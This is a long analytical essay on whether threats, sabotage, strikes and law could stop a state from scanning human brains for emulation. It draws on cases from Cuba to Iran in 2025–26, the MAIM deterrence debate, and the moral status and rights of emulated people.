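The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with a promise. A gunman who says "One more step and I shoot" must also convey "And if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Suppose a holdout gains *G* from emulation. If it refuses to give up its project, other states attack with probability *p*, doing harm *H* and destroying the gain. If it complies, it loses *G*, and somebody attacks it anyway with probability *r*. Complying is the better choice if

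(*p* − *r*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If the state has hidden a copy of its brain file, it keeps the gain even after an attack, and the condition becomes (*p* − *r*)*H* > *G*. The table assumes an 80% chance of attack after a refusal.

| Chance of attack after complying | Harm needed if the attack destroys the gain | Harm needed if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0.25 × *G* | more than 1.25 × *G* |
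| 0.4 | more than 0.5 × *G* | more than 2.5 × *G* |
| 0.6 | more than *G* | more than 5 × *G* |
| 0.8 | no threat works | no threat works |

Bigger bombs do not help in the last row. The only remedy is a more believable promise.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The crisis ended after President Kennedy pledged in return not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Soviet ships carried the missiles home from Cuba in the open, where American aircraft could count them, and the United States kept its pledge not to invade for decades.

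Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and Britain flew out the nuclear equipment, and most American sanctions ended the next year. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces were crushing an uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft attacked his army, and rebels killed him that October. The 2003 bargain did not include protection from his own people, and he had seven years of trade and recognition before the attack. But North Korea's foreign ministry called the bargain a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. When an American official proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government threatened to cancel a summit.

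Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops. Their promise did not require more, because Washington had not wanted to guarantee Ukraine's defence and the English text offers only "assurances". Ukraine might never have been able to use the warheads, so it is hard to say how much safer keeping them would have made it. Still, any government now asked to disarm in exchange for a written promise will consider what happened to Ukraine.

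Emulation makes a promise not to attack a state that complies harder to believe, because the state may be unable to prove that it has complied. Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, much of it secretly and without proper records. It never convinced its enemies, and in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. A holdout that deleted its only brain file would have the same difficulty proving it. Any demand backed by force should therefore be for actions that inspectors can see, such as dismantling microscopes or letting foreign guards into a data centre.

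States that keep their own emulations would also have to reassure other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem in the case of advanced AI, where foreign governments may fear that an American lead would threaten their survival and consider war to prevent it. If the major powers licensed emulations for themselves and forbade them to others, a holdout could reasonably suspect that giving up its project would only leave it weaker against the next demand.

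### How often military threats have worked

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists four reasons scholars have given for thinking that compellence is harder than deterrence. The state making the demand has to act first, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in is humiliating and invites further demands. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

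Sechser collected 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded a change from another state, such as withdrawing from territory or admitting weapons inspectors, and threatened force to back the demand. The target fully complied in 87 cases (41%), but some targets did so only after the challenger had used force, so the figure overstates how often threats alone succeed.

| Cases | Number | Full compliance |
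|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spends more on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spends less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other cases | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger moves troops or holds manoeuvres | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger does neither | 48 | 13% |

Strong challengers did worse than weak ones. Sechser suggests that a powerful state can easily make further demands, so its targets worry that giving in would invite them. Here too, the target lacks a promise that the demands will stop. The selection of cases may also explain part of the pattern because, as with sanctions, the dataset leaves out the easiest successes. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons do not control for other differences.

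Later research supports the view that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for making demands. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time. The value of military signals is less settled. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a thesis on American threats and mobilisations since 1970 that draws on more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on the usual theories about costly signals and reputation, and on theories about assurances. The historical evidence for Schelling's logic may therefore be weaker than the logic itself.

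These figures favour making threats early. Before a state scans its first human brain, "don't start" is a deterrent threat, and the ruler can comply by doing nothing. A year after that first scan, the countries making the threat would be asking him to publicly give up something he had paid for. Based on Sechser's record, they should expect to fail more often than not.

### Bombing nuclear programmes

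Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when governments attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it. In a 2010 article covering 1941 to 2000, they found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. A friendly democracy that hosted emulation companies would therefore probably not be bombed, even if a treaty included that threat. In a 2011 article, they found that some attacks had delayed a programme, but that the benefits were mostly modest.

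In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examined the raid in 2011 using Iraqi sources and found that Iraq pursued a nuclear weapon more intensely after it, although people had cited the raid for years as proof that a single strike could stop a nuclear programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, inspectors and French technicians were watching it, and Iraq's interest in a weapon had been unfocused. After the raid Saddam Hussein gave a secret uranium enrichment programme far more money and attention, and its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000.

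Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and nobody can know what it would have done with the reactor intact. But the new programme was much harder to find. American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors, who could walk through buildings and read documents, later found more than twenty.

Syria is probably the strongest example in favor of bombing. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor there in September 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The project depended on one building and on help from North Korea, so Syria could not easily start again. A plant for scanning human brains would resemble the Syrian reactor if a state bought its microscopes abroad and put them all in one hall. A state that built its own microscopes and trained thousands of people to use them would be more like Iraq.

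### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is the latest test of this kind of pressure. In June 2025 Israel bombed the country for 12 days, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants then known to be running. In terms of physical damage, the attacks achieved much of what their planners wanted.

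The bombing did not settle what happened to Iran's uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms enriched close to weapons grade, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the bombing.

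On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day instead. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, which the visit might have settled. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

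The United States and Israel fought Iran again in 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting out terms for ending the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and shipping would return to the Strait of Hormuz, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The memorandum has not restored nuclear inspections. By September, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was warning that inspectors had had almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

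The dispute was still unsettled in November. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, described talks that might avert another round of fighting. Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), while President Trump called a deal to end the war unnecessary (CBS News, *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*). At a meeting of the U.N. agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

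Whether the strikes succeeded depends on what Iran does next. If it never rebuilds, the strikes will have delayed its nuclear program for a long time. If it enriches the missing uranium in a small hidden plant, the strikes will have made that work harder to detect. Iran also has less reason to believe that concessions bring safety, since Israel attacked in 2025 while Iran was negotiating with the United States.

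For emulation, the centrifuges correspond to microscopes and the missing uranium to a brain file. The comparison understates the attackers' problem, because 440 kilograms of uranium can be in only so many places and cannot be copied. If a strike on a scanning plant drove out the inspectors, other countries would have to guess about a file that might already exist in a dozen copies.

### Threatening sabotage

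A government can also damage a project without bombing it. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy based on this kind of attack, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

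Under MAIM, the United States and China would watch each other's AI projects. If one side seemed close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, the other would sabotage the project. It might start by secretly disrupting the AI's training, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Expecting this should deter both sides from trying to build such an AI. The proposal recommends telling the rival in advance how the attacks would escalate, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

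The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would survive and retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks before its rival has done any harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear efforts.

Within days of the idea's publication, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that it would deter anyone. A state whose project is sabotaged ends up roughly where it would have been had it stopped voluntarily. In the inequality from the discussion of sanctions, *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*, the extra penalty *F* is then close to zero, so a state can expect to gain by trying unless sabotage is certain to work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to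 Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger and might start a war over one it misread.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had written a strategy for it. Their main threshold is a project in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They argue that thresholds need not be exact. For example, the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also think sabotage is worthwhile even if it only slows a project down, because a state that keeps going and fortifies its data centres reveals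 its intentions.

Other critics question whether states could detect a rival's progress or act in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks AI might improve itself so quickly that rivals would have only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Cyberattacks might also stop working as defences improve. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls dangerously unstable.

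The objections about timing and thresholds are much weaker for brain scanning than for AI. A human scan is slow and hard to hide if rushed, and a limit of one cubic centimetre per brain is clear. Sabotage could also be unusually effective. Because imaging destroys the tissue, a computer worm that covertly corrupted the images would force the state to start again with another brain. But if nobody noticed the corruption, the scan might later be run as a damaged person, which is a strong reason not to use this method.

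Once a brain has been scanned, stopping emulation by force presents the same problems as stopping AI, as well as the problem of copies of the scan stored offline. A computer worm can erase the copies on connected computers but cannot reach a drive in a safe.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. This approach is sensible for two rivals that cannot stop each other. However, Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing data centres, which would make it nearly impossible to inspect emulations.

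### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter tells members to refrain from using or threatening force against any state's territory or political independence. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A public threat to bomb a state's scanning plant could therefore break the law even if no attack followed.

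The Charter allows two exceptions. The first belongs to the Security Council:

| Article | What the Council may do |
|---|---|
| 39 | Decide that a situation threatens or breaks the peace |
| 40 | Call for temporary measures to keep it from getting worse |
| 41 | Order sanctions and other measures short of force |
| 42 | Authorise force if sanctions would be, or have been, inadequate |

The UN Security Council could treat an unlicensed human emulation as a threat to the peace, since the UN Charter does not define that term. Authorizing force would take nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so the Council could not authorize it against a permanent member or a state that one protects. The 2011 intervention in Libya has made such votes harder to win. Russia and China abstained on the resolution authorizing it, then complained that the Western powers had turned a mission to protect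 civilians into the overthrow of a government, and blocked several later resolutions on Syria.

The second exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Under a standard they often cite, from an American-British dispute over the burning of the ship *Caroline* in 1837, the need for force must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Very few accept preventive war against a danger that might develop years later. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. Yet the Council did nothing after the Syrian raid, and the United States described its 2025 strikes on Iran as collective self-defence.

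Scanning a brain is not an armed attack, and a state that never joined an emulation treaty would not be breaching it. The legal case for military force would get stronger only if the state was visibly preparing to use its emulations in a war. The law on sabotage is less clear. Many governments judge a cyberattack by its effects, so a worm that started a fire in a data centre would probably count as force, while one that blurred some images might not.

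Members of an emulation treaty could consent in advance to military intervention in their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such clauses permit force without the UN Security Council's approval. But no treaty can remove the UN Charter's protection from a state that has not joined the treaty. The 2025 draft AI treaty would let its members sabotage or attack non-members, which conflicts with this rule, as would an emulation treaty with the same terms.

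### Hitting a plant, a file or a city

Suppose a state puts 16,000 microscopes in one hall to scan a brain in a year, and an attack destroys all of them after six months. The images taken so far survive elsewhere, so 8,000 microscope-years of work remain. If the state can build 1,600 new microscopes a year and uses each one immediately, it finishes after *t* years, where

½ × 1,600 × *t*² = 8,000

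which gives *t* ≈ 3.2 years instead of six months. If the attack also destroyed the images and the remaining tissue, the state would have to start on a new brain and would need about 4.5 years. An embargo on microscope parts would make either delay longer. Force can therefore buy several years at this stage, provided that outsiders use them to negotiate.

A patient state can reduce the damage from an attack by spreading its microscopes across several sites. With 1,600 microscopes at ten sites, a scan takes ten years. If attackers destroy one site halfway through, the other nine need about 5.6 years to finish, which delays the scan by about seven months.

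Once the file exists, an attack has to destroy every copy. If attackers find and destroy each copy with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *k* copies is

*f*ᵏ

If attackers have a 90% chance of destroying each copy of a finished brain map, they have a 35% chance of destroying all of ten copies and a 12% chance of destroying all of twenty. A map fits on a vanload of drives, so making twenty copies would not be difficult. Some could be kept in neutral or allied countries, which the attackers would be unlikely to bomb.

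The computers would still be vulnerable. An emulation running on today's chips would need a site that satellites can see and a missile can destroy in minutes. Repeated strikes on data centres could keep a holdout from running many copies for years, much as Israel has repeatedly bombed its enemies' missile factories. Such strikes would become harder as the hardware shrank. They would also disrupt the data centres' other work, including running hospitals and banks, so attackers would have to weigh civilian deaths against shutting down a few emulations.

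A country that came to depend on emulations might be much easier to hurt. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses Hanson's prediction that emulations would crowd into a few enormous cities, and concludes that a few large bombs could wipe out the whole emulation population. One reason for crowding is to reduce communication delays. A message takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person would experience as a ten-second wait for each reply.

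Concentrating a state's emulations in a few places would tempt rivals to strike first, because an attack could destroy most of its workforce in an hour. If backups survived in distant vaults, the state would lose only its computers and what its emulations had learned since the last backup. It could then restore the population as fast as it could rebuild the machines.

### A society that can replace its losses

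Shulman argues that this ability could undermine deterrence. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either can completely destroy the other by attacking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. A 90% chance of death should deter people who care about their own survival. A superorganism, whose members accept deletion for shared aims, could regard the losses as ordinary. It would capture the other side's resources, build new computers and restore the missing 90% from saved copies.

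How quickly it recovered would depend on the growth rate. Rebuilding from a tenth of the original size takes a tenfold increase, or

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings

Recovery would take a little over three months if the economy doubles every month, about three years if it doubles every year, and about 40 years at RAND's estimated rate for an economy that uses AI agents. A government facing a 40-year recovery would have good reason to fear retaliation. Even the fast recoveries depend on enough chip factories, power stations and mines surviving to restart growth, and an enemy planning its retaliation would target them.

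The example also requires everyone who matters in the aggressor state to be replaceable. The holdouts discussed so far would have biological rulers, whose families and human citizens would have no backups. Emulations that had spent years in different jobs might not accept an old copy as a replacement, as Hanson's objections to superorganisms suggest. A ruler with several saved copies of his own brain is a more plausible danger than a whole society willing to die. If he believed he would wake up in another country after a war, he might take risks that other leaders would not.

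Threatening to kill an emulated leader would work poorly, but a coalition could threaten the computers, electricity and loyal helper he would need to be switched on. It could also ensure that an attack would fail, for instance by keeping its own forces dispersed so that an aggressor who struck first would capture nothing to rebuild with.

### A holdout with nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a ban on emulation would have to reach most of the countries with strong computing industries among them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a first strike against such a state. Let *π* be the chance that the attack disables the enemy's weapons before they are used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. The attack makes sense only if the prize is worth at least

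*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose attacking a holdout state would do the attacker 1 unit of harm, and retaliation would do 1,000. If the attack had a 90% chance of disabling the holdout's weapons, stopping its emulation project would have to be worth about 112 units to justify attacking. With a 50% chance, it would have to be worth about 1,000. If the holdout had only conventional weapons and could do 5 units of harm, it would have to be worth only 7 at the same 50% chance.

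The same paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race where the winner dominates everyone, because a state that waits may lose, whereas waiting in a nuclear standoff keeps it safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Emulation would cause similar alarm only if governments expected growth close to Shulman's estimate.

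Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had more reason to risk one than a coalition trying to close a microscope hall in Russia or North Korea. No coalition is likely to accept even a small chance of losing a city for that goal. Openly attacking the United States or China is not a serious option.

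Other states would still have quieter methods. They could refuse to sell chips, sabotage the scan before it finished, and threaten severe retaliation if the holdout used emulations to attack anyone. This last threat is deterrence, which requires only that the holdout refrain from attacking, and nuclear powers have lived under such threats since 1949. Other states could also offer a licence with inspections, which would let the holdout keep its project legally and give its neighbours some information about it.

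A policy of bombing holdouts could also create more nuclear states. North Korea has nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran has none and has been bombed in two wars. A ruler who planned to scan a human brain and expected an air raid might decide to build a nuclear weapon first. The coalition would then have two programmes to stop instead of one. It should therefore reserve force for the short period when a scan is under way and the holdout has no nuclear protection, and say beforehand exactly which steps, once verified by inspectors, would lead it to call off the attack.

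## The rights of emulated people and limits on the body's power

A human emulation might be a person. If it is, inspectors can't simply destroy it or lock it away as they could secret uranium. Under a treaty that treats emulations only as contraband, they would have to imprison or kill people for somebody else's crime. Protecting emulations is also dangerous, because whoever does it must be able to look inside private computers all over the world, a power no international agency has ever had.

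### From likeness to moral status

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of a dog. If you let me kick your dog, I still harm the dog, even though I don't wrong you. Similarly, an owner's permission would not settle how others may treat an emulation.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, sets out an argument in three lines:

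1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. Therefore some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings.

Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary, so critics attack the second. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. For Kantians the main one is the ability to reason, and for utilitarians it is the capacity for pleasure and pain. A faithful human emulation fits the second premise better than any other machine, because it would reason as its original did and remember the same friends. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly hold that two beings with the same functions and the same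 conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

The weak point in the case for emulated people's rights is the assumption that they would have the same conscious experience as biological people. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a running model of a brain might likewise feel nothing. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the way real neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms, which a program on ordinary chips would only describe. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a similar distinction, in which a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, while a duplicate runs on the same causal processes. By that standard, much of what researchers call emulation might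 be simulation.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so their experience either fades while they go on sincerely reporting it, vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, or stays. Chalmers finds the last option the most plausible. The argument works better for artificial neurons wired into a head than for software on a shared server. A second argument is that an emulation would say it is conscious because of the same internal steps that made the original person say so, whereas a chatbot may be repeating what people have written. It is therefore hard to accept the person's statement as evidence of consciousness and ignore the emulation's.

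A control body could not wait for philosophers to agree. Let *p* be the chance that an emulation is conscious, *W* the wrong of treating a person as property, and *C* the cost of protecting an empty machine. Protection is the better policy if

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *W* is 20 times *C*, any *p* above 1/21, or about 5%, is enough. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a rule without numbers for judging how people treat virtual animals, called the principle of analogy. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle means assuming that an emulation could have whatever mental properties its original had. An emulated mouse would then deserve the care that a laboratory owes a living one. Britain already requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates, and it could extend that law to emulated ones.

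Most people who study the question put *p* well above 5% for at least some machines. *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. It defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare roughly equal to a human's or greater. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

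Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. The organisers recruited largely among people already interested in the subject, so the figures may be too high. However, in a larger survey, AI researchers and members of the American public also put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 at 50%.

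### Four hard cases

If inspectors raid a data centre and delete an unlicensed emulation they find running, they may kill someone who broke no law. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad partly because it ends experience irreversibly, which need not be true of an emulation with a saved state. The inspectors could instead explain to the emulation what they are doing, pause it, save it and move it to a guarded site. An indefinite pause would be close to a death sentence, so a court should have to decide within months where the emulation will run again.

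Running an emulation at full speed would cost about $350 million a year on today's chips. Running it a hundred times slower might save money, but 40 years would pass outside during five months of its life. Investigators would also be tempted to exploit it as a witness. They could restore a thousand copies, question each one differently, and keep the one that talked. The treaty should ban this as firmly as other treaties ban torture.

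An emulation inside a holdout state might instead appeal for asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and have good reason to fear persecution there for reasons such as their political opinions. A court would have to decide whether the emulation is a person and where it is. The emulation can leave only if somebody transmits its file, which creates a safe copy elsewhere but leaves the original with captors who may find out what it did. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive a move from one computer to another, but the original would still be in danger.

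Governments might also welcome such refugees for the wrong reason, to obtain the working brain file each one brings. The receiving country should have to place them in a jointly guarded site and should not be allowed to send them back.

Theft can create a conflict between two people who were recently the same person. Suppose hackers copy Maria, a licensed emulation, and run the copy for a year. When the police recover it, Maria wants it deleted because it knows all her secrets, but the copy wants to live. The law normally returns stolen goods to their owner, which would let Maria have the copy killed. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking, which makes the copy a victim too. A workable rule would let Maria order the destruction of stolen files that nobody has run, but not of a running copy.

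If the copy had run for only ten minutes, some people would call its deletion murder and others a brief loss of memory. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A court cannot settle that dispute, but it could ask the copy what it wants.

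The last case is a military strike on a data centre full of emulations. If each needed only 100 H100-equivalents, the Google site in Nebraska could run about 9,000 of them by late 2028. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it was written for biological civilians. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, concluded that data is not an "object" under that law. An operation that erased all 9,000 emulations but left the building intact might therefore not legally count as an attack on anyone.

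Backups make the harm hard to estimate. A strike would kill residents who had no backup, while those with a copy from the night before in a distant vault would lose a day of memory, or almost three years if they ran 1,000 times faster than a person. Attackers would rarely know whether backups existed. A rule that gave less weight to people with backups would also make it easiest to justify bombing the population whose government had protected it most carefully. Commanders normally reduce civilian deaths by warning people to leave, but a warning here would defeat the attack, because the residents are the files that the attackers want to destroy. This is another reason to confine any use of force to scanning plants, before an emulation exists.

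### Banning creation or caring for the result

All four cases assume that somebody has already created an emulation, which some philosophers would prefer to prevent. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He had already proposed a moratorium to politicians in *Should we fear* (2018). He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial minds might suffer in vast numbers, and nobody can calculate the risk without a theory of consciousness or of suffering. The ban would come with a research programme whose results could end it early or prolong it.

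Metzinger lists four things a system needs before it can suffer: conscious experience, a conscious model of itself, states it would rather avoid, and an inability to recognise its own experiences as products of a model. Engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these, which might work for a machine designed from scratch. But a faithful copy of a human brain would have all four if it was conscious at all, and it would no longer be faithful if engineers removed its ability to feel bad.

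Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that Metzinger makes a category error by giving imaginary machines the properties of real animals. Krzanowski thinks such speculation is fine in philosophy but cannot justify a ban. The objection is fair against claims that all conscious machines would suffer, but Metzinger claims only that they might. It is also weaker against emulation than against other AI, because engineers would deliberately copy a brain known to suffer.

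A more serious problem is that a ban adopted because no one knows whether emulations can suffer could prevent anyone from finding out. Metzinger concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might produce the first case of it. Sandberg thinks people may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain. A strict ban would probably also stop work on mouse emulation, which could give governments enough warning to control human scanning.

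The first human emulations are likely to suffer badly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Early versions are barely coherent. Engineers adjust them by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and for part of that time Emma's mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. The company then tests her by secretly placing her in invented situations. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until somebody solves these problems. The first real human emulation will probably be a composite too, so a history like Emma's is plausible.

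Sandberg, like Bostrom and Shulman, puts more weight on what creators owe emulations after making them. He says that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, and that their makers would have a duty to look after them and might not be allowed to switch them off. Running a hundred such patients on today's chips would cost $35 billion a year. Bostrom and Shulman want creators to make only minds that are likely to be glad they exist, and to avoid making miserable ones even if those minds would approve of being created, since an engineer could design them to approve. They would require minds to give informed consent before working, but do not fully trust that consent, because an employer could find one unusually obedient person and make a million copies. They also suggest spending around 0.1% of a system's running costs on saving its state, so that someone could revive it later.

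A ban and a duty of care fit together better than this division suggests. Chomanski warns that outlawing emulations could hand the business to unscrupulous people on a black market, and their victims would need care. But if the public always pays for that care, a holdout could create emulations and send other countries the bill. The control body could make each licence holder deposit enough money to run the emulation indefinitely on the interest:

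deposit = yearly cost / interest rate

At 3% interest, the deposit would be almost $12 billion at today's prices and about $6 million if running an emulation fell to $20 an hour. Only the first amount is high enough to work as a ban. A renewable ban on running human emulations is the better choice until animal emulations show how much suffering the process involves, with a duty to care for any human emulations that appear anyway.

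### Emulated police and world government

Emulations could serve as the police needed to enforce a ban. Shulman points out that a government could copy one loyal, well-tested person billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. Frequent resets would keep the copies loyal. There might be one officer for every other resident, whereas the East German Stasi had one full-time employee for about every 180 people. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

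Identical officers are dangerous because tyrants normally need the cooperation of many different people. On 9 October 1989, security forces in Leipzig held back from about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Suppose each of *n* independent officers has a chance *r* of refusing an order to shoot. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 1,000 officers each independently have a 1% chance of refusing, at least one refusal is practically certain. If all 1,000 are fresh copies of one person facing the same situation, they will nearly always decide alike, so the chance of any refusal stays close to 1%.

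Hardware would limit such a force for a long time. If each officer needed 100 H100-equivalents, assigning one officer to every person in a country of 10 million would take a billion H100-equivalents, about 50 times the number of leading AI chips in the world today. Ordinary AI could watch people much sooner and more cheaply. But a few hundred loyal copies in the posts that control weapons and computers might be enough for a coup.

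The economist Bryan Caplan described the political side of this danger in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat". Totalitarian governments have tended to soften when their leaders died or their officials lost faith, and their subjects could see that freer countries were richer. Under a world government, subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Emulation would weaken the other checks, since an emulated ruler need not die and police officers who lost faith could be replaced with copies saved while they were still loyal.

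A body that licenses brain scans would have far less power than a world government. The IAEA, for example, has existed for almost 70 years and still cannot get access to a tunnel at Isfahan. Keeping states separate would not guarantee freedom, because a tyranny that developed emulation first could conquer the freer countries Caplan relies on. Caplan's argument applies more strongly to what the body might become, because once an emulation can run on a small rack of servers, effective enforcement would require searching ordinary offices and homes.

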